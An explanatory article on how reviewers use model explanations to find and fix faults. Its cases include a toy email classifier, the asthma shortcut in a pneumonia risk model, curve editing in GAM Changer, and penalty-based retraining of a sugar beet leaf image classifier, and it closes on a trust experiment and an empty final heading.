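# How safety auditors use explanations to find and fix faults in AI systems

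## How a person debugs a model through its explanations

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that gives people a readable account of why a machine-learning model produced its output. This account, called an explanation, may be a heatmap that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output, a list of weighted words, a rule, or a passage of written reasoning. A reader may only want to know whether to trust the output, but can also use the explanation to find and correct a fault in the model, as a programmer uses an error log. A reviewer is anyone who inspects explanations and gives feedback on them, whether a developer, a doctor or a member of the public. A safety auditor is a reviewer who looks for ways a system could cause harm.

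In *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, a survey from December 2023, Baker and Xiang described goal-driven AI systems, which are robots and software agents that pursue goals on their own, presenting explanations to human safety auditors. They wrote that the auditors' feedback could improve the systems' safety and failure tolerance, meaning how well a system keeps working, or fails without harm, when an input, a part or an assumption breaks. They discussed this alongside fairness debugging, in which people had already used explanations of loan models to flag unfair decisions and adjust the model.

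Baker and Xiang rely on a single review of the field for the safety half of the claim. One section earlier, they summarize that review more modestly, saying that explanations help people notice problems early and step in before a failure. That falls short of improving the system. An operator who stops a robot in time prevents an accident but doesn't change the robot's program.

*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) reviews the methods by which such systems explain their plans and actions. It describes no safety auditors and reports no experiment in which a reviewer's feedback left an agent measurably safer. Its closest examples each lack some part of the process of using an explanation to find and fix a fault. Doctors can trace the steps behind an agent's diagnosis and correct the diagnosis if it is wrong, but this does not necessarily fix the agent.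 Hayes and Shah built software that let coworkers recognise a robot controller's defective behaviour by asking when it performs an action or why it did not, but the review mentions no repair. Floyd and Aha simulated a patrol robot that switched to another behaviour if it estimated that the operator could not trust it, but it explained the change only afterwards. Tabrez and Hayes devised a version of Sudoku in which the robot corrected the human players, interrupting them when they were about to make a losing move.

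Sado and colleagues propose a feedback phase in their research roadmap, but it would mainly tune the explanations, for instance which elements to include and which channel to use. They conclude that current approaches are "still in their infancy". On safety, then, the sentence in Baker and Xiang is a proposal with a precedent in fairness work.

### The debugging loop

The procedure has five steps: explaining, inspecting, giving feedback, changing the model and testing the change. This section illustrates them with a mail program that sorts messages about sport into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. The program has learned from five messages in each, and a colleague named Bob happened to write all five of the hockey ones. The example simplifies EluciDebug, a prototype from *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues,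 2015) that used the same two sports.

Like EluciDebug, the program uses a naive Bayes classifier. For each folder it takes the share of training messages that the folder holds, multiplies it by the probability of every word in the new message given that folder, and picks the folder with the larger product. It estimates the probability of a word in a folder as

(1 + occurrences of the word in the folder) / (number of words tracked + occurrences of all tracked words in the folder)

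where the added 1 keeps an unseen word from reducing the whole product to zero. Suppose the program tracks ten words, which occur twenty times in total in each folder. "Bob" occurs five times under hockey and never under baseball, so its probabilities are 6/30 and 1/30. "Pitcher" occurs three times under baseball and never under hockey, which gives 4/30 and 1/30. Now Bob writes about a pitcher. His name favours hockey by six to one, "pitcher" favours baseball by four to one, and the message goes to hockey with 60 per cent confidence.

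The program then displays the words behind its choice, with "Bob" in the largest type. A reviewer sees that the sender counts for more than the subject. She has found a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that will not hold in use. She gives feedback by removing "Bob" from the list of words. The program recalculates with the remaining nine words and now assigns the message to baseball with 77 per cent confidence. To close the loop, she tests the changed program on messages that played no part in the correction, including hockey messages from Bob, for which his name was a helpful clue.

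She could instead have dragged the message into the baseball folder. The program would have learned from that example and sorted the message correctly from then on. But the fault would have remained in the model, which would still have treated Bob's name as evidence for hockey by about three to one.

Testing has to cover the reviewer as well as the software. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the American defence research agency DARPA, recommends measuring how the person and the machine perform together. Even a completely accurate explanation is of little use if it leads reviewers to make the wrong correction.

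### What reviewers see and what they give back

Two surveys review the methods. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) compares fifteen studies of models that process text. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) also covers images, recommendations and tabular data. Of the 22 methods in the second survey's table, fifteen are for debugging. The others help people teach a model from scratch or edit the rules of one that already works.

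A local explanation accounts for one output, as the display of Bob's message does, and a global explanation accounts for the model as a whole. Thirteen of the fifteen text studies used local explanations. These are concrete, but a person has to read them one at a time, so researchers look for ways to choose which to read, such as explaining only the model's errors. Global explanations avoid that work but give less detail. Lertvittayakumjorn's own global method worked better on an obvious fault, gender bias in an abusive-language detector, than on a subtle one that arose when a model trained on reviews of one type of product was used on reviews of another.

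Example-based explanations identify the training items that most influenced an output. One technique estimates how the output would differ had the model been trained without a given item, which makes it useful for finding wrong labels. However, users in an early study by Stumpf and colleagues found keyword lists easier to understand than similar examples.

Internal explanations describe the model's own components. In the gender-bias work, crowdworkers judged a neural network's learned features, shown as word clouds, and the developers disabled the irrelevant ones and retrained the network. A comparable unit in large language models is the sparse autoencoder feature, a direction in the model's internal activity that a second network finds. It often matches a concept people can name. Language models also produce a chain of thought, the text in which they reason before acting or answering, which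 a reviewer can read without special tools.

Feedback takes several forms, and the form of the explanation largely settles which are available.

| Feedback | In the mail example | What usually happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The reviewer moves the message to baseball | It learns from one more example |
| Marked region | She highlights "pitcher" as the part that should count; in an image she would outline pixels | Developers add a training penalty for reliance on anything else |
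| Changed weight | She lowers the bar that shows the importance of "Bob" | The parameter changes at once |
| Removed feature | She strikes "Bob" from the list | It recalculates without the word |
| Written correction | She writes that the sender is no guide to the sport | Software or a developer turns the sentence into one of the other forms |
| Changed training data | She adds baseball messages from Bob | Developers retrain it |

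Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni group the methods in the last column into three: adjusting the model's parameters, improving the training data, and influencing the training process. Adjusting parameters needs no retraining, but the model must be simple enough for a person to understand its parameters, and the size of the adjustment can be a guess. In one study, researchers raised a word's weight by 20 per cent for the class it supported and lowered it by 20 per cent for the other. This gave good results, but nobody established why 20 per cent was the right amount. Improving the training data helps any kind of model. As of 2021, no study had compared the three methods to find out which suits which task.

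Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) used explanations to improve a classifier of newsgroup posts by changing its training data. The training posts were full of shortcuts, such as the punctuation habits of people who wrote in a particular group. The researchers showed crowdworkers ten predictions with a relevance score for each word, asked which words should not have counted, deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model. They did this for three rounds, and the model classified new text more accurately after each one.

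Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed research on human feedback and report that people concentrate on the few features that surprise them most and ignore the rest, and that laypeople are poor at setting weights. They advise developers to combine feedback from several reviewers and let those reviewers check it before it changes the model.

### Faithful explanations

If the mail program had displayed "pitcher" in large type and left out "Bob", the reviewer would have found nothing to correct. An explanation is faithful when it shows what caused the model's behaviour. An explanation that is plausible but not faithful can hide a fault, or lead a reviewer to look for one that does not exist.

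Kulesza and colleagues distinguish between an explanation's soundness, the extent to which each part of it is true of the system, and its completeness, the extent to which it covers the system. An explanation is less sound if it describes a neural network as a decision tree, and less complete if it shows only ten of the ten thousand words a model uses. An explanation of a naive Bayes model can be both sound and complete, since it can show the same numbers the model uses in its calculation. Complex models usually require a separate method that runs afterwards and estimates what mattered to the output, often by changing the input and observing how the output changes.

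Such estimates can go wrong in predictable ways. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles the values of one feature across the data and records how far the model's performance falls. Baker and Xiang point out that the result misleads when two features are correlated. If Bob signs every message "Cheers", shuffling his name may barely lower performance, because the sign-off carries the same information. The name will then seem unimportant.

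Written explanations can also mislead by sounding plausible without reflecting how the system chose its action. Sado and colleagues describe a system by Ehsan and colleagues that explains the moves of a software agent in the arcade game Frogger. The researchers recorded people thinking aloud while they played, then trained a network to produce similar remarks for the agent's moves. The remarks sound like a human player's reasons, but nothing in the method ties them to the calculation that picked the move. A chain of thought, by contrast, is written before the model acts, so it may help produce the action, but auditors have to test this case by case. Readers' approval is a poor substitute for that test. In an experiment by Hase and Bansal, which Sado and colleagues also cite, the explanations that people rated as good were not reliably the ones that helped them.

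### Explanatory debugging

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned from hand-written rules, could already put their goals and strategies into words, as Mueller and colleagues recount. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) later argued in *Explanatory Debugging* that the rules software learns from its user form a kind of program, which the user should be able to debug. In their approach, the software explains its predictions to the user, who explains corrections back to it.

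The 2015 paper added the principle that explanations should be sound and complete without overwhelming the reader. Users should also be able to make corrections inside the explanation itself, undo them easily, and see even their small effects. The system should always honour what users tell it. Teso and colleagues apply these principles across the whole field and find that no general method satisfies all of them.

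The rule about honouring feedback fits sorting email, its original setting, better than safety. The owner of a mailbox decides what belongs in each folder, so her corrections are right almost by definition. A doctor who corrects a model of patients' risk can be wrong about the risk, and following her correction will then make the model worse.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the approach on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Each had thirty minutes to make EluciDebug as accurate as possible, starting from ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty participants had the full program, with its explanations and its controls for adding, deleting and reweighting words. The other 37 had a version without the explanations or controls and could only label messages. The researchers measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier puts messages in a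 folder where they don't belong or misses messages that do belong there.

Participants with the full program reached an average F1 of 0.85 after labelling an average of 47 messages, while the others reached 0.77 after labelling 182. Those with the full program also understood the classifier better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a questionnaire against 10.4. Most of that gap came from knowing which inconspicuous words happened to sway the predictions, the knowledge a reviewer needs to catch something like Bob's name. But most people in both groups did not correctly answer any question about the influence of folder size, even though the full program showed it in a bar chart.

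The ranking reversed when the researchers rebuilt every classifier offline with all the words in the labelled messages instead of a short list. Plain labelling then produced an F1 of 0.94 and explanatory debugging 0.87. The labellers' advantage came from quantity, since they never did better at an equal number of actions. Explanations thus saved effort when examples were scarce, but labelling worked better when labels were easy to get. Scarcity is probably the more relevant condition for safety work, because rare failures supply few examples, but the experiment did not test that. The experiment also cannot separate the value of seeing explanations from the value of better controls, since one group had both and the other had neither. The result dates from 2015 and concerns a very simple classifier. Even by 2021, only two of the fifteen studies in the survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had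 used pre-trained language models.

### Finding a fault, removing it, and making the system safer

Researchers disagree about what debugging a model includes. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that some use the term only for finding the cause of errors, while others, including themselves, also require a fix. A safety audit also needs to check separately whether the reviewer found the fault, whether the feedback removed it, and whether the system became safer, because success at one does not establish the others.

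A reviewer can find a fault and still fail to remove it. If the mail program can no longer use Bob's name, it can use his "Cheers" instead, so the same shortcut remains. Feedback can also weaken a fault that nobody has found. For example, enough labelled messages can reduce the effect of Bob's name on the program's predictions, even if no one knew about that effect. Four of the fifteen text studies replaced human reviewers with simulated ones that supplied correct feedback automatically. Such experiments can show that the right correction works, but not that a person looking at the explanation would have thought of it.

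Removing a fault may leave the system no safer, or make it worse. Repairs to individual predictions can together reduce overall performance, a danger that Wu and colleagues named "local decision pitfalls". An average score can also improve while harmful errors increase. For example, a hospital's mail program becomes more dangerous if it misfiles fewer messages in total but more of the urgent ones. EluciDebug's trial used a questionnaire to measure whether people understood the classifier, and F1 scores to measure whether their corrections helped. It could not have detected an increase in harmful errors, because misfiling the trial's messages, on subjects such as baseball, harmed nobody.

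## Doctors correct a pneumonia risk model

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on real patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that they made this decision after another model learned a misleading pattern about patients with asthma.

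Another program in the project had learned rules that people could read. According to one, patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatics home without that care.

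The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried about faults they couldn't see. If pregnant women also received intensive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So they chose logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight and change it.

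### A model made of curves

Logistic regression loses accuracy because risk does not rise in a straight line with age or temperature. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve. Caruana and colleagues had data on 14,199 patients from the original project, 10.86 per cent of whom had died. They trained such a model on 9,847 of them and kept the other 4,352 for testing. The data held 46 features for each patient, including age, medical history and laboratory tests. The model calculates

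log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

where each f(…) is a separate curve or, for a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, a pair of values. The terms with two features capture combinations: cancer, for example, raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The software ranked all 1,035 possible pairs and kept ten, so the whole model consists of 56 graphs. To turn the total, s, into a probability, the model computes 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

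Suppose a patient's score starts from a baseline of −2.0, her age adds 0.8, her asthma subtracts 0.5, and her other terms are zero. The total is −1.7, which gives a 15.4 per cent risk of death. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the total rises to −1.2 and the risk to 23.1 per cent. A hospital that admits everyone above 20 per cent would then admit her. A doctor who believes asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could instead set the term to +0.5, which would raise the risk to 33.2 per cent. The data are not enough to determine which edit is right, because they mostly show what happens to asthmatics who receive intensive care.

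This model is unusually well suited to debugging because its curves are the calculation itself. They are both sound and complete, as Kulesza and colleagues define those terms. Caruana and colleagues also centred every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, which lets a reviewer delete one without pushing the predictions up or down overall. A neural network has no separate asthma curve to delete, so correcting the network takes less direct methods.

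The researchers compared the model with less readable ones on patients held out of training. They measured AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. They repeated the comparison on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmissions |
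|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model was thus readable with almost no loss in performance. The table leaves out neural networks, which may still have performed slightly better than the additive model, since they had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same patients in the 1990s.

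### What the curves revealed

The asthma graph immediately showed that the model gave patients with asthma a lower risk score. The researchers had known about this fault for twenty years, so it is weak evidence that such graphs help people discover faults. Two other graphs are stronger evidence because they showed patterns nobody had noticed in the original project. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. They proposed editing both terms if further investigation confirmed this, but did not report such an investigation.

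The curves also exposed problems in the data. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that the data had no heart rates in that range. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on what the model is for. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana argued that the unedited model suits a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get. A doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know what would happen without that care. The test data come from the same hospitals as the training data, so a model scores higher if it keeps the asthma effect, and no accuracy figure could have revealed the fault. Only people who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics could recognise it.

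Reading every graph becomes impractical as models grow. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, so the researchers explained it one patient at a time, listing the six terms that added most to that patient's risk. Such a list can help a doctor judge one prediction, but a fault in a term that rarely ranks in any patient's top six could go unnoticed.

### GAM Changer

Editing a curve in 2015 required writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors edit curves in a web browser. Users can select part of a curve and drag it, flatten it, draw a straight line across it, force it to rise or fall steadily, or set it to zero. One panel recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, for all patients or for a subgroup. Another shows which other features the affected patients tend to share. A third records every edit with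 a time and a written reason, and lets the user undo it. The program makes users review all their edits before they save the model.

The team, which included physicians, used it to edit a model trained on the same pneumonia data. A machine-learning researcher made the changes during a video call with a physician and two colleagues. They set the asthma term to zero, which Wang and colleagues call a conservative edit because one could argue that asthmatics should have a higher risk. Caruana and colleagues do argue that asthmatics are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital, in which case zero is still too low.

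The team also made two changes to the age curve. The model's predicted risk jumped by 4.89 per cent between the ages of 86 and 87, so they replaced the jump with a gradual rise starting at 81. Above 100, the predicted risk fell to the level of patients 30 years younger, so they raised it to match that of patients slightly under 100. This second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program and lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients. Both had survived, but the edited model now classed them as likely to die. The 5,000 came from the training data, so this check did not test the model on new patients. Wang and colleagues give no comparable figure for the asthma edit.

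Another physician on the team edited a model that predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on data from 26,564 children at a large hospital. Its risk curve for body temperature dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would lower the fever before treating for sepsis. The physician considered it "deeply safer" to remove unpredictable behaviors from a model, and flattened the dip for fear that it would make sick children look healthier than they were.

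The physician raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though most such readings were probably measurement errors, because a missed case of sepsis does more harm than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues point out that the opposite holds in screening for prostate cancer, where false alarms do more harm. Such an edit adds a judgement about harm to the model as well as medical knowledge.

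Wang and colleagues then asked seven data scientists to try the program for about an hour each on a model of loan repayment. On a seven-point scale, they rated it an average of 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7 for enjoyment. The participants had volunteered through the message board of a software library for additive models, and they worked from a list of suggested edits. The study shows that the program appeals to people who already use such models. It did not measure whether the participants' edits improved the loan model, or whether they could have found a fault without a prompt.

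The participants disagreed about a suggested edit to raise the score of applicants with almost no debt. The model rated these applicants as less likely to repay than people with a little debt. Five of the seven participants thought this pattern made sense, since such applicants may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one of them because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another participant declined to raise it without asking a finance expert.

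### Correlated features

Deleting the asthma term may not remove the effect of asthma, because the other curves don't change and some may already contain part of it. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 features, and a patient with asthma may well have one of them on record. If those curves reflect the same intensive care, the edited model will still underestimate the risk for some patients with asthma.

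Dropping asthma from the data and retraining the model could make this worse, because the other features would then absorb more of the effect. In the 2022 talk, Caruana instead advises leaving the suspect feature in during training, letting the model become as biased as it can, and editing the term afterwards. The developers of InterpretML, an open-source library for these models, have seen the same problem when they force a curve to rise steadily during training, as the model tends to compensate for the constraint through correlated features. They suggest that correcting the curve after training may work better, but say that this needs more research.

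A model can divide an effect between correlated features almost arbitrarily. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) examines boosted trees, which are small decision trees trained one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. If two features carry nearly the same information, tiny numerical differences determine which one an early tree uses, and that leaves less for the other to explain. The additive models in InterpretML also use boosted trees but take the features in turn, which should reduce the problem but does not remove all ambiguity. Chang, Tan, Lengerich and colleagues (2020) compared algorithms for training additive models and found that equally accurate models can learn different or even contradictory curves. A doctor might therefore correct a fault in one model that is absent from another trained on the same patients.

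Correlation can also hide a fault from the reviewer, as in the example of Bob's sign-off. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) finds the same problem in additive models, and its tests include a healthcare dataset. GAM Changer opens on the feature with the highest importance score, so a reviewer who works down from there may never reach features that are important only as a group. The paper provides a way to score a group of features together without retraining the model. A reviewer of the pneumonia model could use it to examine asthma, wheezing and lung disease as one group.

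### When the doctor is wrong

The edit for patients over 100 was reasonable but could be a mistake. Caruana and colleagues thought the drop in risk was probably an accident of having so few patients that old, but they also raised the possibility that people who reach 100 are unusually resilient. If so, the edit overstates their risk and could lead to unnecessary hospital admissions. Hospitals expose patients to infection, and Caruana and colleagues note that low-risk patients are safer at home.

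Edit logs let a colleague see who changed a curve and why, and restore the old one. This gives some protection, but someone still has to notice that an edit is bad. One of the data scientists thought the log would also help in writing documentation for a company's auditors, but worried that anyone could now add whatever relationship they wanted to a model. Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards cannot prevent harmful or malicious edits.

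Auditors can test whether a pattern is noise by retraining the model on other patients or other years. If the jump in risk at age 86 disappears, it was probably noise. The asthma effect would probably remain, because other hospitals also treat asthmatics intensively. Data without the effect would have to come from asthmatics who didn't receive that care, and withholding care to collect such data would usually be unethical.

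Testing on held-out patients has the same limit. It can catch an accidental edit that ruins the model's predictions or harms a subgroup. But the score can drop either because an edit correctly removed the effect of past treatment or because a doctor made a mistake, and auditors can't tell which from the score alone.

### Evidence from patients

Neither Caruana and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues showed that an edited model improved any patient's outcome. Wang and colleagues regarded accuracy as a secondary measure and planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance over time. Such evidence is still needed. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) states in its introduction that predictive models have not yet improved early diagnosis of sepsis in children.

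Medical researchers now use additive models widely, but they mostly test how well the models predict, not how much a doctor's corrections improve them. *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery* describes a model that predicts heart damage around the time of an operation. The researchers trained it on patients from 2014 to 2021 and tested it on patients from 2022 and 2023, which is a stricter test than a random split because medical practice changes over time. They also compared it with other algorithms and an existing risk index. Measuring the value of a doctor's corrections would require comparing the same model before and after them. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) observed that few studies of readable models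 in health care even involve clinicians in inspecting the trained model.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging research on explanations by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it demonstrates that the action helps. The paper is mainly about neural networks, but both standards fit this case. The pneumonia edits are very precise, down to the year of age at which a curve changes. The evidence that they help is still mostly the doctors' own reasoning, which is persuasive for asthma and much less certain for patients over 100.

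## Image classifiers corrected through their heatmaps

An image classifier usually has many layers of learned weights, and no single weight represents anything a reviewer could recognise and edit. Researchers have instead shown reviewers a heatmap of the image regions that influenced a decision, asked which regions should not have counted, and retrained the network with the answers. This is a form of explanatory interactive learning, in which the model learns from each correction before it presents its next prediction.

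Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied it to a sugar beet disease in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. Their network had learned a shortcut, much as the pneumonia model had with asthma, although a wrong diagnosis in their laboratory would have harmed nobody.

### Infected leaves on agar

Cercospora leaf spot is the most destructive leaf disease of sugar beet. The researchers sprayed plants with the fungus that causes it, cut discs two centimetres wide from the leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient gel, and photographed each disc on five consecutive days. This gave 2,410 images, 1,906 of infected leaves and 504 of healthy ones. The camera recorded many wavelengths from violet to near infrared. The researchers trained one network on this full spectrum and another on ordinary colour images extracted from it. They put all five pictures of a disc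 in either the training data or the test data, so that a network could not score well by recognising individual discs.

The full-spectrum network reached 99 per cent accuracy and the colour network 89 per cent, averaged over the two classes so that the many infected leaves did not dominate. The 99 per cent looked suspicious because only about half the infected samples had visible spots.

The researchers used Grad-CAM heatmaps to find out what the networks relied on. The last image-processing layer of such a network produces a stack of coarse maps, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly it pushes the output towards the chosen class, adds the weighted maps together, discards negative values and enlarges the result to cover the photograph. The researchers then grouped similar heatmaps by computer so they could examine a few strategies instead of thousands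 of pictures.

For healthy leaves, the full-spectrum network relied on large areas of the leaf, but for infected leaves it relied on the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The researchers measured the light reflected by the agar and found that it differed between healthy and infected samples, which supported the heatmaps with evidence independent of the network. A farmer's field has no agar, so the network's accuracy there could have been far lower.

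A plant biologist on the team decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a classification. The researchers applied her rule by giving every image a mask that marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant. They call this a simulated interaction because she did not correct the images one by one.

### New examples from a marked region

One way to use such a mask is to change the training data. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposes a procedure called CAIPI. It trains a classifier on a few labelled images, then picks an unlabelled image that is likely to be informative, usually one the classifier labels with low confidence. It shows the reviewer the image, the prediction and an explanation from LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues that hides parts of an input and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

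If the prediction is wrong, the reviewer supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts of the image that should not have influenced the prediction. For each marked part, the program makes several copies of the image that differ only in that part, which it fills, for example, with random values or values from other images of the same class. The copies keep the original label. The program then adds them to the training data, retrains the classifier and picks the next image.

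A reviewer of the leaf classifier could mark the agar under an infected disc, and CAIPI would then add five copies of the disc to the training data, each on agar of a different colour and all labelled "infected". The agar's colour doesn't predict the label among these copies, so using it doesn't help the network classify them. CAIPI changes only the data, so it works with any kind of model.

Teso and Kersting tested the copying step on 70,000 small pictures of clothing, each with a grey square added in a corner. In the training pictures, the square's shade indicated the type of garment. In the test pictures, the shade was random. Without corrections, a network classified 48 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82 per cent, and adding three copies raised it to 85 per cent. The reviewer was a program that marked the square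 perfectly every time.

### A penalty on the wrong reasons

The other way leaves the data alone and changes what the network is trained to do. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for sensitivity to the marked regions. Training minimizes the following loss:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual one for classifiers, and is small when the network gives a high probability ŷ to the correct class k of each image n (y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The middle term is new. A is the reviewer's mask, which is 1 wherever pixel j of image n should not count. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities would change if that pixel changed slightly. The penalty is zero wherever A is 0, so an image without a mask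 counts as an ordinary training example.

Suppose a classifier takes only two inputs, the spottiness of the leaf, x₁, and the brightness of the agar, x₂. It calculates the probability of disease as p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))), and a reviewer has marked x₂ as irrelevant. The derivatives of the two classes' log probabilities, log p and log(1 − p), with respect to x₂ are (1 − p)w₂ and −p·w₂, which add up to (1 − 2p)w₂. The penalty is the square of this sum, weighted by λ₁. If p is 0.9 and w₂ is 2, the square is (−0.8 × 2)² = 2.56. Halving w₂ at the same p would cut it to 0.64.

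But if p is 0.5, the penalty is zero whatever the weight, even though the probability is most sensitive to the agar at this point and a slight change in brightness can change the diagnosis. This does little harm in this small model, because all images share the same w₂ and the penalty on confident predictions lowers it. A neural network can be sensitive to the agar in some images and not in others, so it could still rely on the agar in the uncertain cases without being penalized. Ross and colleagues also tried penalizing only the log probability of the predicted class, which would give a penalty of 1 in the example instead of zero. They found the two versions comparable and kept the sum because it was slightly more stable.

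A network can also lower the penalty by making all its predictions less confident. When Ross and colleagues set λ₁ too high, their network did no better than guessing. They recommend a value that makes the first two terms roughly equal. The usual method, choosing the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, would fail here because those data normally contain the same shortcut.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. Each digit had its own shade of square in training, but the shades were random in testing. Without the penalty, the network classified 55 per cent of test images correctly. When masks marked the squares for the penalty, it classified about 96 per cent correctly, as it did on the original digits. On a set of small artificial colour images, masks for about 50 images, or 0.2 per cent of the data, were enough to switch the network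 from one rule to another, provided that every training batch included some.

Ross and colleagues also considered reviewers who don't know what is wrong. Their program trains one network, masks the pixels to which it was most sensitive, trains a second network under the penalty, and repeats. An expert can then compare several accurate networks that rely on different things and choose the most sensible. On the digits, the second network matched the accuracy of one trained on images without grey squares.

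### The corrected leaf classifier

Schramowski and colleagues chose the penalty for their leaf images, applying it at the layer that Grad-CAM uses instead of at the pixels. They also weighted the classes to make up for the shortage of healthy leaves. After retraining, the full-spectrum network's heatmaps covered only the leaves, and for infected samples they often highlighted the spots.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty acts on the gradients that Grad-CAM uses to make its heatmaps, and the researchers had chosen λ₁ by looking at the heatmaps. A more independent check is to change the background and see whether the diagnosis changes. The researchers had no photographs without the misleading gel, so they painted over the background of the test images, once with its own average colour and once with the average of whole images.

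| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full spectrum, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Full spectrum, average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Full spectrum, average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

With the second kind of paint, the original network did no better than chance, while the corrected one still diagnosed 82 per cent of the images correctly. The corrected network's four-point loss of accuracy on the original images is therefore no sign of damage, since relying on the agar improves accuracy on those images. However, it also lost accuracy on the painted images, and nobody tested it on leaves in a field. The loss on the painted images may mean that it still relies partly on the background, or that those images look unlike anything in its training data.

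The correction failed for the colour network. The researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000 but could not make it ignore the background completely. The corrected full-spectrum network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible colours, which the colour images lack. A reviewer can correct a network's reliance on a shortcut only if the data contain better features for it to use.

The same paper describes a photograph classifier that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture. Training with the tags marked moved the heatmaps away from them and lowered test accuracy from 78 to 73 per cent. The test pictures of horses also carried the tags, so some of the lost accuracy may have depended on them.

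### Trust in a model with wrong explanations

A reviewer who sees a bad explanation should trust the model less, even if its answers are right. Schramowski and colleagues tested whether people do this, using an artificial task with 106 participants. They told participants that a three-by-three grid of black and white squares was positive if both top corners were white. The participants then watched a supposed AI classify thirty grids, and its accuracy rose to 100 per cent over three blocks of ten. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw red dots on the two squares that supposedly mattered most to the AI, and these dots soon settled on the correct corners. A third group saw dots that settled on the wrong squares.

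The third group trusted the AI significantly less than the other two did, and did not become significantly more confident that the AI had learned the right rule as its answers became perfect. Correct explanations did not significantly change overall trust compared with no explanations. In an earlier version by Teso and Kersting with 17 students, 35 per cent believed the system had learned the right rule when they saw only its answers, 65 per cent when they also saw correct explanations, and 12 per cent when they saw wrong ones.

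So people judge a model less favourably when they recognise that its reasons are wrong. These participants could easily recognise wrong reasons because they knew the right rule in advance. Experiments with planted faults test whether reviewers also notice shortcuts that nobody has told them about.

### Answers of yes or no

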